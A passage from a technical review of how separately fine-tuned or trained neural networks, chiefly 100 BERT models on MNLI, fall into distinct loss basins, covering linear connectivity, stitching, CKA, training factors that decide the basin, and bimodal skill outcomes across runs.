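Real networks also show variety within a connected region. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) examines groups of networks where every mixture of the members has low loss. All the members of such a group had only a small number of correct predictions in common. This measure overstates how much any two members differ, because each added network can only shrink the set that all of them get right, but the members clearly weren't copies of one another. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş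 and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Lion and colleagues as evidence that one basin can contain as much diversity as several.

Two BERT models in the same cluster can also differ by more than the cluster averages do. The best of the 100 models scored 55 percent on lexical overlap and must belong to the larger MNLI cluster, since no model in the smaller one scored above about 16 percent. The larger cluster averages 30 percent, so some of its members are at least 25 points apart, compared with about 20 points between the averages of the two clusters.

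Mixtures can also behave differently from the models they come from. When Juneja and colleagues mixed two "heuristic" models, the loss on the HANS lexical-overlap items fell well below that of either model, though accuracy didn't improve as consistently. They concluded that the "heuristic" basin contains models that generalize better than the ones training produced.

Linear connectivity also can't be equivalent to having the same mechanism unless it is transitive. If models A and B have the same invariances, and B and C do too, then A and C must as well. But A and C can have a loss barrier between them even if each is linearly connected to B. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that talk of a single "linearly connected mode" makes sense only if connectivity is transitive.

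An evaluator who finds no barrier between a model and its successor still needs to run the behavioural tests. The absence of a barrier makes some large changes of mechanism less likely, but the two models could still differ on unfamiliar inputs as much as models inside the main BERT cluster do.

### Where the BERT models diverge

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) examined the same MNLI models with two other methods. It used ordinary MNLI data to compare all 190 pairs among twenty models, the ten with the best lexical-overlap scores and the ten with the worst.

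The first method was model stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. BERT has 12 layers that process the text in turn, so a stitched model might use layers 1 to 6 from model A and layers 7 to 12 from model B. If the stitched model still does the task, B's later layers can use the output of A's early layers.

Two models from the same group could be stitched together at any layer with almost no drop in accuracy. Stitching models from different groups also had little effect when the join came early, but accuracy fell sharply once the first model supplied more than 75 percent of the layers. The groups therefore seem to process text in much the same way for about nine layers and diverge in the last three.

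Stitching often uses a small trained layer to translate between the two models. The layer can hide differences, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) shows with models that rely on different cues. Brown and colleagues used no translating layer, so their test didn't have this weakness.

The other method was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the models' internal activity without combining their weights. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activity of a layer in each model, with one row per piece of text and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Then

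$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the two layers represent the texts with the same structure, and lower when they don't. According to Brown and colleagues, CKA also separates the groups in the later layers. One sentence in their paper has the score higher between groups than within them, which would mean the opposite. It is probably a slip, because they also converted the scores into distances and report that the groups form two distinct clusters.

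These results support the split that Juneja and colleagues found, but they have limits. Brown and colleagues picked their groups from the extremes and did not try to cluster all 100 models, so their results don't show whether the other 80 divide in two. Stitching is also similar to weight averaging, since both test whether the weights of one model work alongside those of another.

CKA is more independent, but models can differ in internal activity without differing in behaviour. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows this in simple linear networks, where the internal representation can change while the function stays the same.

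### Are the clusters real?

Spectral clustering always returns the number of groups requested, so it divided even the RoBERTa models in two, although their heat map showed no clear clusters. The convexity gaps between these models were about as large as those between the BERT models. Large gaps alone therefore don't show that models form groups.

The evidence that BERT models form two groups comes from the blocks in the heat map and the way the models move during training. On QQP, models near the centre of a cluster moved further towards it as training went on, while some "heuristic" models near the edge drifted into the larger cluster. This suggests that models settle in two regions with a gradual boundary between them, so not every model can be clearly assigned to one group.

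### Strategy or general quality?

Models that do well on ordinary tests usually do better on unfamiliar inputs too, so the smaller clusters might just contain worse models, without any difference in strategy. Juneja and colleagues tested this by comparing how well ordinary tests and tests on unfamiliar inputs separate the clusters. The table gives the separation in standard deviations of the larger cluster. A negative number means the smaller cluster did better.

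| Task and test | From the larger cluster's average to the smaller cluster's average | From the larger cluster's average to the best model in the smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-distribution | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| MNLI, HANS lexical overlap | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| QQP, in-distribution | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| QQP, PAWS | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| CoLA, in-distribution | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CoLA, out-of-distribution | −2.60 | −2.60 |

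On QQP, the ordinary test separates the clusters better by either measure, so general quality is a serious explanation there.

On MNLI, the answer depends on the measure. Juneja and colleagues relied on the best model in the smaller cluster, which favours HANS by 1.30 to 1.00, whereas the averages favour the ordinary test by 2.50 to 1.86. Their better argument uses the constituent items in HANS, on which models with higher MNLI accuracy tend to do worse. The 12 models in the smaller cluster tend to do better on these items, but they should do worse if they were simply worse models.

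CoLA provides the clearest evidence against general quality as the explanation, because the model that stood apart was exceptional only on unfamiliar sentences. However, this evidence comes from a single model. The paper's text places that model 0.6 standard deviations from the average on the in-distribution test, but its table gives 0.06. The table is right, because the scores of 0.601 and 0.600 differ by 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.017. The correct figure slightly strengthens the paper's argument.

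### Would a simpler measure do as well?

The straight-line distance between two models' weights also predicted HANS scores, and it takes much less computation than a convexity gap because it doesn't require running interpolated models on any examples.

Distance and barriers could be two views of the same thing. If the loss curved downwards equally sharply on every line between models, with curvature $c$, two models a distance $d$ apart would have a barrier of

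$$B=\frac{c\,d^2}{8}$$

The barrier would then give no information beyond the distance. Juneja and colleagues considered an extreme case, in which all the models lie around the edge of one round hill, with no separate basins.

They replied that a given increase in the convexity gap goes with a larger increase in distance for pairs within a cluster than for pairs in different clusters, which a single round hill wouldn't explain. But they saw no sharp division between the two kinds of pair, and they left open the possibility that distance matters most for behaviour. Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barriers are strongly correlated in some settings but not in others, so one can't always be used as a proxy for the other.

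The barrier therefore has no proven advantage over distance for detecting groups among the BERT models. It is easier to interpret, though, because it shows that averaging the models would make performance worse.

### Could the neurons just be in a different order?

Juneja and colleagues failed to find a better order for BERT's neurons, but this is weak evidence by itself. According to Kiss and colleagues, the first successful attempts to match neurons this way needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual.

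Reordering isn't the only symmetry in these models. By also allowing operations such as rotations, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found low-barrier or barrier-free lines between separately trained language models of the GPT-2 type in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. This contradicts Lubana and colleagues, who thought that other symmetries were unlikely to matter. Results for larger models are mixed. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports a low barrier for Pythia with 6.9 billion weights and a much higher one for OLMo-7B.

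Neuron reordering is a strong reason to distrust barriers between models with separate pretraining. It matters less for the BERT models, which all began with their neurons in the same order, so a reordering would have to arise during fine-tuning in some runs and not others. The stitching results make that unlikely in the first nine layers, which can be swapped between models without realigning their neurons. In the remaining layers, the groups still differ under CKA, and reordering can't explain this because reordering or rotating the neurons doesn't change the CKA score.

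### Curved paths between the clusters

Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between "heuristic" and "generalizing" MNLI models along which the MNLI loss hardly changed. The two clusters are therefore separate basins only in the sense used here, where a basin has to contain the straight lines between its models.

The models along these curves did badly on HANS. On the plotted path, the loss on lexical-overlap items peaked between the two ends, even though the MNLI loss stayed nearly level. Along the straight lines, the MNLI loss peaked but the HANS loss did not.

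A barrier in the ordinary loss doesn't show that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs gets worse there, and a path without a barrier can pass through models that generalize poorly. The link between barriers and strategies holds for the models that training reaches, but it may not hold for points between them.

For fine-tuned language models, the evidence linking loss barriers to different ways of solving a task comes mostly from one set of 100 BERT models. Convexity gaps, stitching and CKA all separate the models that do best on lexical overlap from those that do worst, and general model quality doesn't explain the results on constituents. The QQP and CoLA results add much less evidence. A developer who finds a barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same network has good reason to look for a difference in behaviour, but would still need diagnostic tests to find out what the difference is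 and whether it matters.

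## What decides which basin a run ends in?

The training recipe determines which basins a run can reach and how likely each one is, and chance determines which of them the run ends in. For BERT, the pretrained weights, the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the examples all affect the outcome. In experiments on smaller networks, so do the training data, the depth of the network and the optimizer, the rule that turns each batch's errors into weight changes.

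### What pretraining settles in advance

Juneja and colleagues suggest treating pretraining as a prior over basins, meaning the probability of each basin before fine-tuning begins. A network that starts from random weights could end up in almost any basin. The pretrained image classifiers that Neyshabur and colleagues tested nearly always ended up in the same one. BERT is in between, with runs ending in one of a few basins. On MNLI, 12 of the 100 runs ended in the smaller cluster, so the true probability of landing there is probably between 6 and 20 percent.

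In the language models they fine-tuned, Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between how far apart two models' weights were and the size of the barrier between them, so closeness alone doesn't explain which pairs connect. Many researchers still expect a single basin. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual argument that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the models stay close together in the pretrained network's basin.

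RoBERTa is the main evidence that better pretraining could remove the clusters, because it showed no clear ones on MNLI. It also did significantly better than BERT on the lexical-overlap items. Juneja and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT could still benefit from longer pretraining. But the comparison can't show that longer pretraining made the difference, because RoBERTa's pretraining also used a slightly different objective and different settings.

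Kwok and colleagues varied only the length of pretraining. They fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps on each of five tasks, and measured how easily a small disturbance produced a barrier. Longer pretraining didn't consistently make the models more stable. On two tasks, both natural language inference, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. The researchers speculate that it had fitted its pretraining data too closely. Longer pretraining also sometimes made OLMo, a larger language model that generates text, less stable when they fine-tuned it on maths problems.

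These results are consistent with the RoBERTa finding, because they concern barriers between pairs of models, and RoBERTa has large barriers without clear clusters. But they make it unsafe to assume that more pretraining will lead every run to the same basin.

### The output layer and the order of the examples

BERT turns each pair of sentences into 768 numbers, and the new output layer converts these into scores for the three MNLI labels. This layer has only about 2,300 of the model's roughly 100 million weights. But every update to the other weights is calculated through it, so different starting values in this layer push the whole network in different directions from the first step.

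The order of the training examples may be enough by itself to decide which basin a run ends in. The software that Juneja and colleagues used for CoLA apparently gave every run the same starting output layer, yet one run in 48 still separated from the rest.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, measured the effects of initial weights and example order separately. They trained 270 small transformers from scratch to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit all the training data. The first accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the second also requires them to nest properly. Only the first rule accepts "())(", because the second closing parenthesis has nothing to close. Changing the initial weights had a similar effect to changing the example order on which rule a model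 followed. Either change could move a model's score on strings like this one by more than 90 percentage points, while its accuracy on ordinary strings stayed at 99 percent or higher.

If the random output layer helps send BERT runs into different basins, training that layer first should make the runs more likely to end in the same one. Juneja and colleagues tried this with a method that Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2022. The method first freezes the pretrained network and trains only the output layer, then trains the whole model.

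The first step has no separate basins to fall into. With the rest of BERT frozen, each example always produces the same list of numbers $h$. If $w_j$ holds the output weights for label $j$, the loss on an example with correct label $y$ is

$$\ell(W)=\log\sum_j e^{\,w_j\cdot h}-w_y\cdot h$$

The first term is a convex function of the weights and the second is linear, so the whole loss is convex. For any two output layers $W_1$ and $W_2$,

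$$\ell(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2)\le\alpha\,\ell(W_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(W_2)$$

This inequality means that the loss barrier is zero. Wherever the output layer starts, training moves it towards the same low-loss region, so every run begins the second step from nearly the same place.

The convexity gaps between the resulting MNLI models were much smaller, and the strong clusters disappeared, although one slight outlier remained. That fits the argument, which guarantees only that the runs share a starting point. They can still end in different places because the second step isn't convex and the order of the examples differs between runs. Scores on the lexical-overlap items shifted only slightly, so the method made the models more alike without making them much better at avoiding the heuristic.

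### How early runs separate

Splitting experiments show when a run's final basin is determined. In one, Frankle and colleagues copied a partly trained network and finished training the copies separately. For ResNet-20, the basin was determined within the first 3 percent of training.

The copies in that experiment kept receiving different batches after the split, so it can't show how small a difference is enough to separate them. Kwok and colleagues removed this noise by changing one copy slightly at the split and then training both on the same batches. At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably produced a barrier between two ResNet-20 networks. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when made 0.5 percent of the way through training. After half of training, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, still had an effect.

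The copies start with their neurons in the same order, and searching for a better order afterwards didn't lower the barriers. The researchers therefore argue that the copies learn different functions. Larger batches, raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable. But a wide, shallow network with a slowly raised learning rate still had barriers when disturbed at the beginning of training. In BERT too, disturbances early in fine-tuning led to larger barriers than later ones.

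Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, ran a splitting experiment during the pretraining of small language models. Instead of barriers, they measured how much the copies' predictions disagreed, and compared this with the disagreement between fully separate runs. If the copies share the first $b$ units of a run of length $T$, the share of disagreement lost is roughly

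$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

The table applies this formula to the four splitting points they used.

| Training completed before the split | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 62.5% | 70% |

Disagreement fades gradually here. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues didn't look for clusters, so the curve can't show when a model settles into one. The curve does matter for estimating a noise floor. A developer might save money by training reference models from a late shared checkpoint, but those models would disagree less than separate runs do, so the estimate would be too low.

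### What keeps runs in a basin

More training may not get a run out of a poor basin. Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gaps between all their QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary changed course, but the central ones settled deeper into their basins. The researchers concluded that the basins trap runs and that the models in the smaller cluster don't just need more time.

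That conclusion holds for three passes through the data, which is all they tested. Longer training might still change the outcome, as it does for BERT's HANS scores.

The trapping is puzzling because low-loss curved paths often connect separate basins, including the two MNLI clusters, and the random noise in training could in principle carry a model along such a path. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) offers an explanation based on curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move off the path.

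They illustrate it with a particle in a valley. The floor runs in the direction $y$ and is perfectly level, while the walls rise in the direction $x$:

$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2$$

Here $g(y)$ is the curvature of the walls at each point along the valley. Noise of strength $T$ keeps knocking the particle off the floor, and the average of $x^2$ is $T/g(y)$. Off the floor, the ground slopes slightly towards the wider part of the valley. On average this gives a force along the valley of

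$$-\frac{T}{2}\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)}$$

which pushes the particle towards lower curvature. (The paper's formula omits the factor of one half, which doesn't affect the direction.) Without noise, $T$ is zero and the force disappears. Over a long time, the particle's chance of being at $y$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{g(y)}$, so it is half as likely to be at a point where the curvature is four times as high. A network has many steep directions, and their effects multiply. If ten directions all became four times as curved, the chance would fall to about one in a thousand.

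Di Carlo and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Along curved, low-loss paths between separately trained networks, the curvature of the loss rose sharply away from both ends. They then placed networks partway along a path and resumed training, moving the weights back onto the path after every few steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even where this meant a slightly higher loss. As the explanation predicts, they drifted faster when smaller batches or a higher learning rate made training noisier.

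The researchers also repeated Frankle and colleagues' splitting experiment. As the copies shared more training, the loss barrier between them disappeared before the rise in curvature did. Two models can therefore have no loss barrier between them and still be unlikely to drift from one to the other.

Nobody has yet shown that curvature traps the BERT runs, since these experiments used only image classifiers. The experiments also forced the networks to stay near a chosen path, and without that constraint, training moved them in other directions. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that curvature may also keep training away from solutions that generalize badly, but they didn't test this.

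### Training data that supports two rules

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, and controlled how strongly the training data favoured each of two rules for doing so. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the right question is "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can produce this question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English).

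All the training questions fitted both rules. The test used sentences that the two rules turn into different questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model scores 100 percent if it always follows the hierarchical rule and zero if it always follows the linear one.

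The models also had to copy some statements unchanged, and these statements affected whether they learned the hierarchical rule. When none of the statements had a clause such as "who doesn't sing" interrupting the main clause, all 50 seeds failed to learn the rule. When all of them had one, most seeds learned it. Every model scored 100 percent on ordinary test questions in both cases.

With a mixture of statements, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs settled on one rule and finished at either zero or 100 percent. In others, the score kept swinging during training, so the final result depended partly on when training stopped. Qin and colleagues note that the scores are clearly bimodal only after they exclude these unstable runs. A developer who included every run would see some models between the peaks and couldn't assume that each of these belonged to one of the two groups.

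Variety in the data mattered too. With fewer than 5 different sentence structures among the copied statements, models memorized the structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the proportion of runs in each group can also change with model size.

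### Depth, weight decay and the optimizer

Other parts of the recipe can add or remove a group. In the parentheses experiment, none of the 90 one-layer models learned the nesting rule, while two-layer models strongly tended towards it. Three-layer models varied the most.

Weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, also had a large effect. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without it, 18 judged the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, while all 60 trained with it used the counting rule. Those 18 models didn't use the first-symbol heuristic on ordinary strings, where it would have given many wrong answers. Li and colleagues think that the heuristic was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

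In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved that the choice of optimizer can also separate solutions. They compared AdamW, long the standard choice for large networks, with the newer Muon. With weight decay, AdamW favours solutions whose largest single weight is small, while Muon favours solutions whose weight matrices don't stretch any input very much.

Their example is a network with two neurons and a dataset in which every input $a$ has an opposite, $-a$. A neuron that outputs zero for negative values can respond to only one input in each pair, so the two neurons have to divide the inputs between them. For the division to change, a neuron has to stop responding to one input before it can respond to the opposite one. At that moment, the network outputs zero for an input whose correct answer isn't zero, so the loss rises. The researchers chose data for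 which AdamW and Muon favour different divisions, so every path between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution, however curved, has a loss of at least 0.5 somewhere along it.

The separation depends on the network being narrow. In sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, the solutions favoured by each optimizer form a connected set. Whether the AdamW and Muon sets overlap depends on the data and the strength of weight decay, but zero-loss paths join them either way. The researchers also trained small GPT-2 models with both optimizers. After matching up the internal structure of an AdamW model and a Muon model, they found a path with one bend between the two along which the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. The proof shows that changing the optimizer can put a successor in a different basin from its predecessor, but there is no evidence yet that this happens in large language models.

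### Can the final cluster be predicted early?

Juneja and colleagues suggest that connections between models early in training might predict their final heuristics. Their QQP results make this plausible, but they didn't report how often a model's early cluster matched its final one. Models near the boundary between clusters are the hardest to predict and the most likely to switch.

*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) reports that the training settings and records from the first five passes through the data together explain 92 to 99 percent of the variation in final test accuracy. Predicting accuracy would hardly help to tell which basin a BERT run will end in, because the BERT runs share the same settings and all score about 84 percent on MNLI. Even ordinary performance can be hard to predict when only the seed differs. In *PolyPythias*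 (2025), a study of 50 language-model pretraining runs, reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

A model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can also settle much later than its accuracy on ordinary ones. In the parentheses experiment, models that learned the nesting rule often settled on it long after they had mastered the ordinary strings. A forecast of this behaviour made as soon as ordinary accuracy levelled off could therefore be wrong.

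Li and colleagues had more success predicting the behaviour of finished models. They examined attention heads, the components that control which parts of the input a model draws on, and looked for any whose activity on ordinary strings tracked whether the parentheses were properly nested. Among the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96 percent mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The method missed about a third of the models that followed the rule, because they had no such head. It also required knowing in advance which two rules the models might have learned.

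## How common are clustered outcomes in language models?

Nobody has measured how often models trained with the same recipe fall into separate groups, because that would take dozens of runs for each of many recipes. The studies with the most runs find clusters mainly when they test a specific skill that only some of the models learn. Runs usually form a single group on broad benchmarks and training loss.

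Many studies train only three to five models per recipe, which is too few to find a small cluster reliably. If 12 percent of runs belong to a minority cluster, as with BERT on MNLI, three runs will include none from that cluster 68 percent of the time. The chance of including none is 53 percent with five runs and still 8 percent with twenty.

### Three tasks with many runs

Zhao and colleagues trained at least 80 models for most of their settings and found bimodal scores, meaning scores with two separate peaks, on three quite different tasks.

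For the first task, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size. None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. Once models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads in each layer, some runs did well and others still failed. The high-scoring group appeared suddenly at that size rather than splitting off gradually from the rest.

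The second task used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. Pretraining 80 such models would have cost too much, so the researchers imitated separate runs. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The result depended on MMLU's share of the mixture.

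| Share of MMLU in the training data | MMLU accuracy across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs around 25% or above |

Guessing would score 25 percent, so a score near zero means that the model didn't produce valid answers. The two groups at 10 percent therefore differ mainly in whether they learned the answer format, and some models in the better group may just be guessing. Hartigan's dip test, a standard check for more than one peak, strongly supports the split. Its p-value was below 0.001, so a distribution with one peak would very rarely produce data this uneven.

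The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B also split into two groups, but on other mixtures, where the researchers trained 20 models each. At the same 10 percent, all its runs scored around the guessing level or above. The larger model seems to need less MMLU data to learn the format, so its split occurs at a different proportion of MMLU data. The difference may not be due to size alone, because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice.

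The third task was turning statements into questions, which Qin and colleagues had studied earlier. Larger models were more clustered on this task. When 90 percent of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models formed one group scoring around 70 percent on the unfamiliar sentences. Most six-layer models scored near 100 percent and the rest near zero. The researchers think the three-layer models were too small to learn either rule consistently.

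These results suggest that clusters can appear once a model is large enough for some runs to learn a solution, and that they disappear when more size or data makes one outcome almost certain.

### How a gradual change can look like a jump

Researchers have argued for years about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size. Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation based on clusters. If a share $p$ of runs succeed with average score $s$, and the rest fail with average score $f$, the average over all runs is

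$$m = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that successful runs score 80 percent, failed runs score zero, and the share of successes rises steadily with size.

| Model size | Successful runs | Average of all runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| Medium | 45% | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| Very large | 75% | 60% | 80% |

The average rises by 12 points at each step, but the most common score jumps from zero to 80. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see only zeros and 80s. In this example, one medium model and one large model would land in different groups 51 percent of the time.

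The addition results follow this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy mostly changed gradually, except between two and three layers, where successful runs first appeared. In a similar counting task with 250 seeds, one seed produced a sudden jump as models grew and another produced a nearly steady rise, with the same data and settings.

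On the counting task, the average accuracy of four-layer models fell and then rose again as the models became wider. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so the fall came entirely from a drop in the share of runs that succeeded. A developer who replaced a model with a wider one could see a large loss of skill for the same reason.

### Could the scoring create the groups?

A strict scoring rule can exaggerate differences between models. Suppose a model has to get 40 digits right in a row. If it gets each digit right 99 percent of the time, it will get 67 percent of the answers right. At 95 percent per digit, it will get 13 percent right, and at 90 percent only 1.5 percent. Models with slightly different skill could therefore look like successes and failures.

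To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues replaced the addition score with a measure that has no cutoff. For each problem, they found the digit on which the model had the highest loss, then averaged these worst losses over all the problems:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i L_i(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test problems and $L_i(x)$ is the loss on digit $i$ of the answer to problem $x$. This measure changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change, but the addition models still formed two groups. The failed models had not learned the procedure, rather than coming close and scoring zero only because the scoring was strict. The counting models split less clearly on this measure because the failed runs' losses varied more.

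On MMLU and question formation, the runs stayed bimodal when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Using loss, the researchers also found extra groups among models with accuracy close to zero.

The distribution of the ordinary training loss across 80 seeds, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the clusters belong to particular skills and don't come from general variation in training. The clusters probably don't show up in the training loss because it is an average over all tokens (words or parts of words). If a skill affects one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on that token by 2, it lowers the average loss by only 0.002. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 between the losses of five models with 300 million weights. Two equally large, bell-shaped groups with that spread would show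 separate peaks only if their centres were more than 0.016 apart. The training loss could therefore have a single peak whether or not the runs had split on the skill.

### Failed repairs and collapsed runs

Several studies from 2026 report that some runs of the same training recipe fail while others succeed. These studies use larger models or more practical tasks, but most have too few runs to establish that the outcomes form two groups.

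Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, tried to correct mistakes made by a 35-billion-weight model that operates websites from screenshots. On a copy of a job site, the model kept failing to click the filter for remote jobs. The researchers trained it to click the filter and measured how often it did so on screens from new attempts. Across ten runs, the success rates seemed to cluster around 0.09 in about 40 percent of runs and around 0.80 in the rest.

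Sahu and Pandey write that the dip test rejects a single peak, but their p-value is 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The p-value was 0.38 with only five runs. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) is stricter and allows a claim of bimodality only below that cutoff, so by its rule their result would only suggest bimodality. They also found that a mixture of two bell curves fits the scores better than one bell curve. This is weak evidence for two groups, because scores bunched against the limits of 0 and 1 can favour two curves even when there is only one group.

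The training data also matters. When the researchers trained on different samples from a single batch of data, none of 24 runs had a success rate below 0.10, compared with 3 of the 10 runs that produced the apparent split. Differences in the data therefore seem to account for much of the failure group, and a developer who fixed the data as part of the recipe might not see that group. But the data can't explain everything, because two runs of the same setup had success rates of 0.05 and 0.86.

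Sahu and Pandey suggest that the repair is unreliable because the original model gave the right click almost no probability. This can't be the full explanation, since the model gave even less probability to stopping at the end of a task, yet it learned to stop in nearly every case. A different model with 7 billion weights learned the difficult click, and none of its runs collapsed.

Sumit, Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, studied distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Their small model had 1.5 billion weights and had to choose which of two to four software functions matched a request. The table shows the accuracy of every run for five of the methods.

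| Training method | Accuracy of each run (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 87.4, 85.6, 85.6, 83.8, 77.5, 75.7 |
| Imitating the larger model throughout | 82.0, 81.1, 62.2, 48.7, 31.5 |
| Treating rephrased requests alike | 85.6, 82.9, 80.2, 77.5, 52.3 |
| Imitating the larger model only when it is right | 86.5, 83.8, 0.9 |
| Imitating the larger model from the fifth pass on | 85.6, 83.8, 81.1, 79.3 |

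The researchers describe the three middle methods as bimodal because each had at least one run below 55 percent. That label is too strong for the method that uses imitation throughout, whose scores are spread widely enough that they could form one broad group. The run at 0.9 percent clearly stands apart, but it is one of only three. In that run, the model usually wrote out its reasoning and stopped before naming a function, whereas in the other collapsed runs it named the wrong function.

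Delaying the imitation may prevent collapse, but four runs are too few to establish it. Even if each run had a one in five chance of failing, all four would succeed 41 percent of the time.

The clearest split between success and failure comes from pretraining on noisy data. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into the training text of models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights and trained 20 models per setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value for at least 600 steps.

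Among runs of a model with 540 million weights, none diverged when 30 percent of the text was noise, all diverged at 70 percent, and some diverged at levels in between. Deeper models diverged more easily, and one with 35 layers did so in 15 percent of runs with only 5 percent noise. No run on clean text diverged. Rescaling some of the numbers inside the attention layers prevented divergence even at the highest noise level.

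These failures are easier to handle than the BERT clusters because a diverged run is obvious from its training loss and a developer would discard it.

### Evidence that runs mostly agree

Much of the variation between runs on ordinary tests may not reflect differences in model quality. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and divided the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half scored only 0.02 percentage points above average on the other, so their good scores had come from luck with particular images.

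Jordan then estimated how much the models would differ on an unlimited supply of similar test examples. If runs make errors on different examples independently, some variation in the total is unavoidable, just as the number of heads varies between sets of coin flips. Subtracting this leaves the variance that reflects real differences between models:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(V-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\right)$$

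Here $n$ is the number of test examples, $V$ is the variance of the error rate between runs, and $v_i$ is how much the result on example $i$ varies between runs. The table gives the square roots of $V$ and $\hat\sigma^2$, in percentage points. The BERT models learned to recognize paraphrases, and each size had 1,000 runs.

| Model and task | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated true standard deviation |
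|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| BERT-base, paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Most of the variation in BERT-base disappears after this correction, but almost all the variation in BERT-large remains. Jordan attributes the remaining variation in BERT-large to unstable fine-tuning, in which test accuracy can vary by more than 15 points.

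Unfamiliar inputs were the other exception. Across training runs of ImageNet classifiers, the estimated true standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan's result is therefore compatible with the BERT clusters, which appeared on unfamiliar sentences. Test-set noise can't explain the spread in HANS scores. Independent errors on the 5,000 lexical-overlap pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points, but the models' scores ranged from 5 to 55 percent.

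Jordan's result also does not hold for every test of a language model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores on a 1,000-question benchmark varied about twice as much between fine-tuning runs as the choice of questions would explain.

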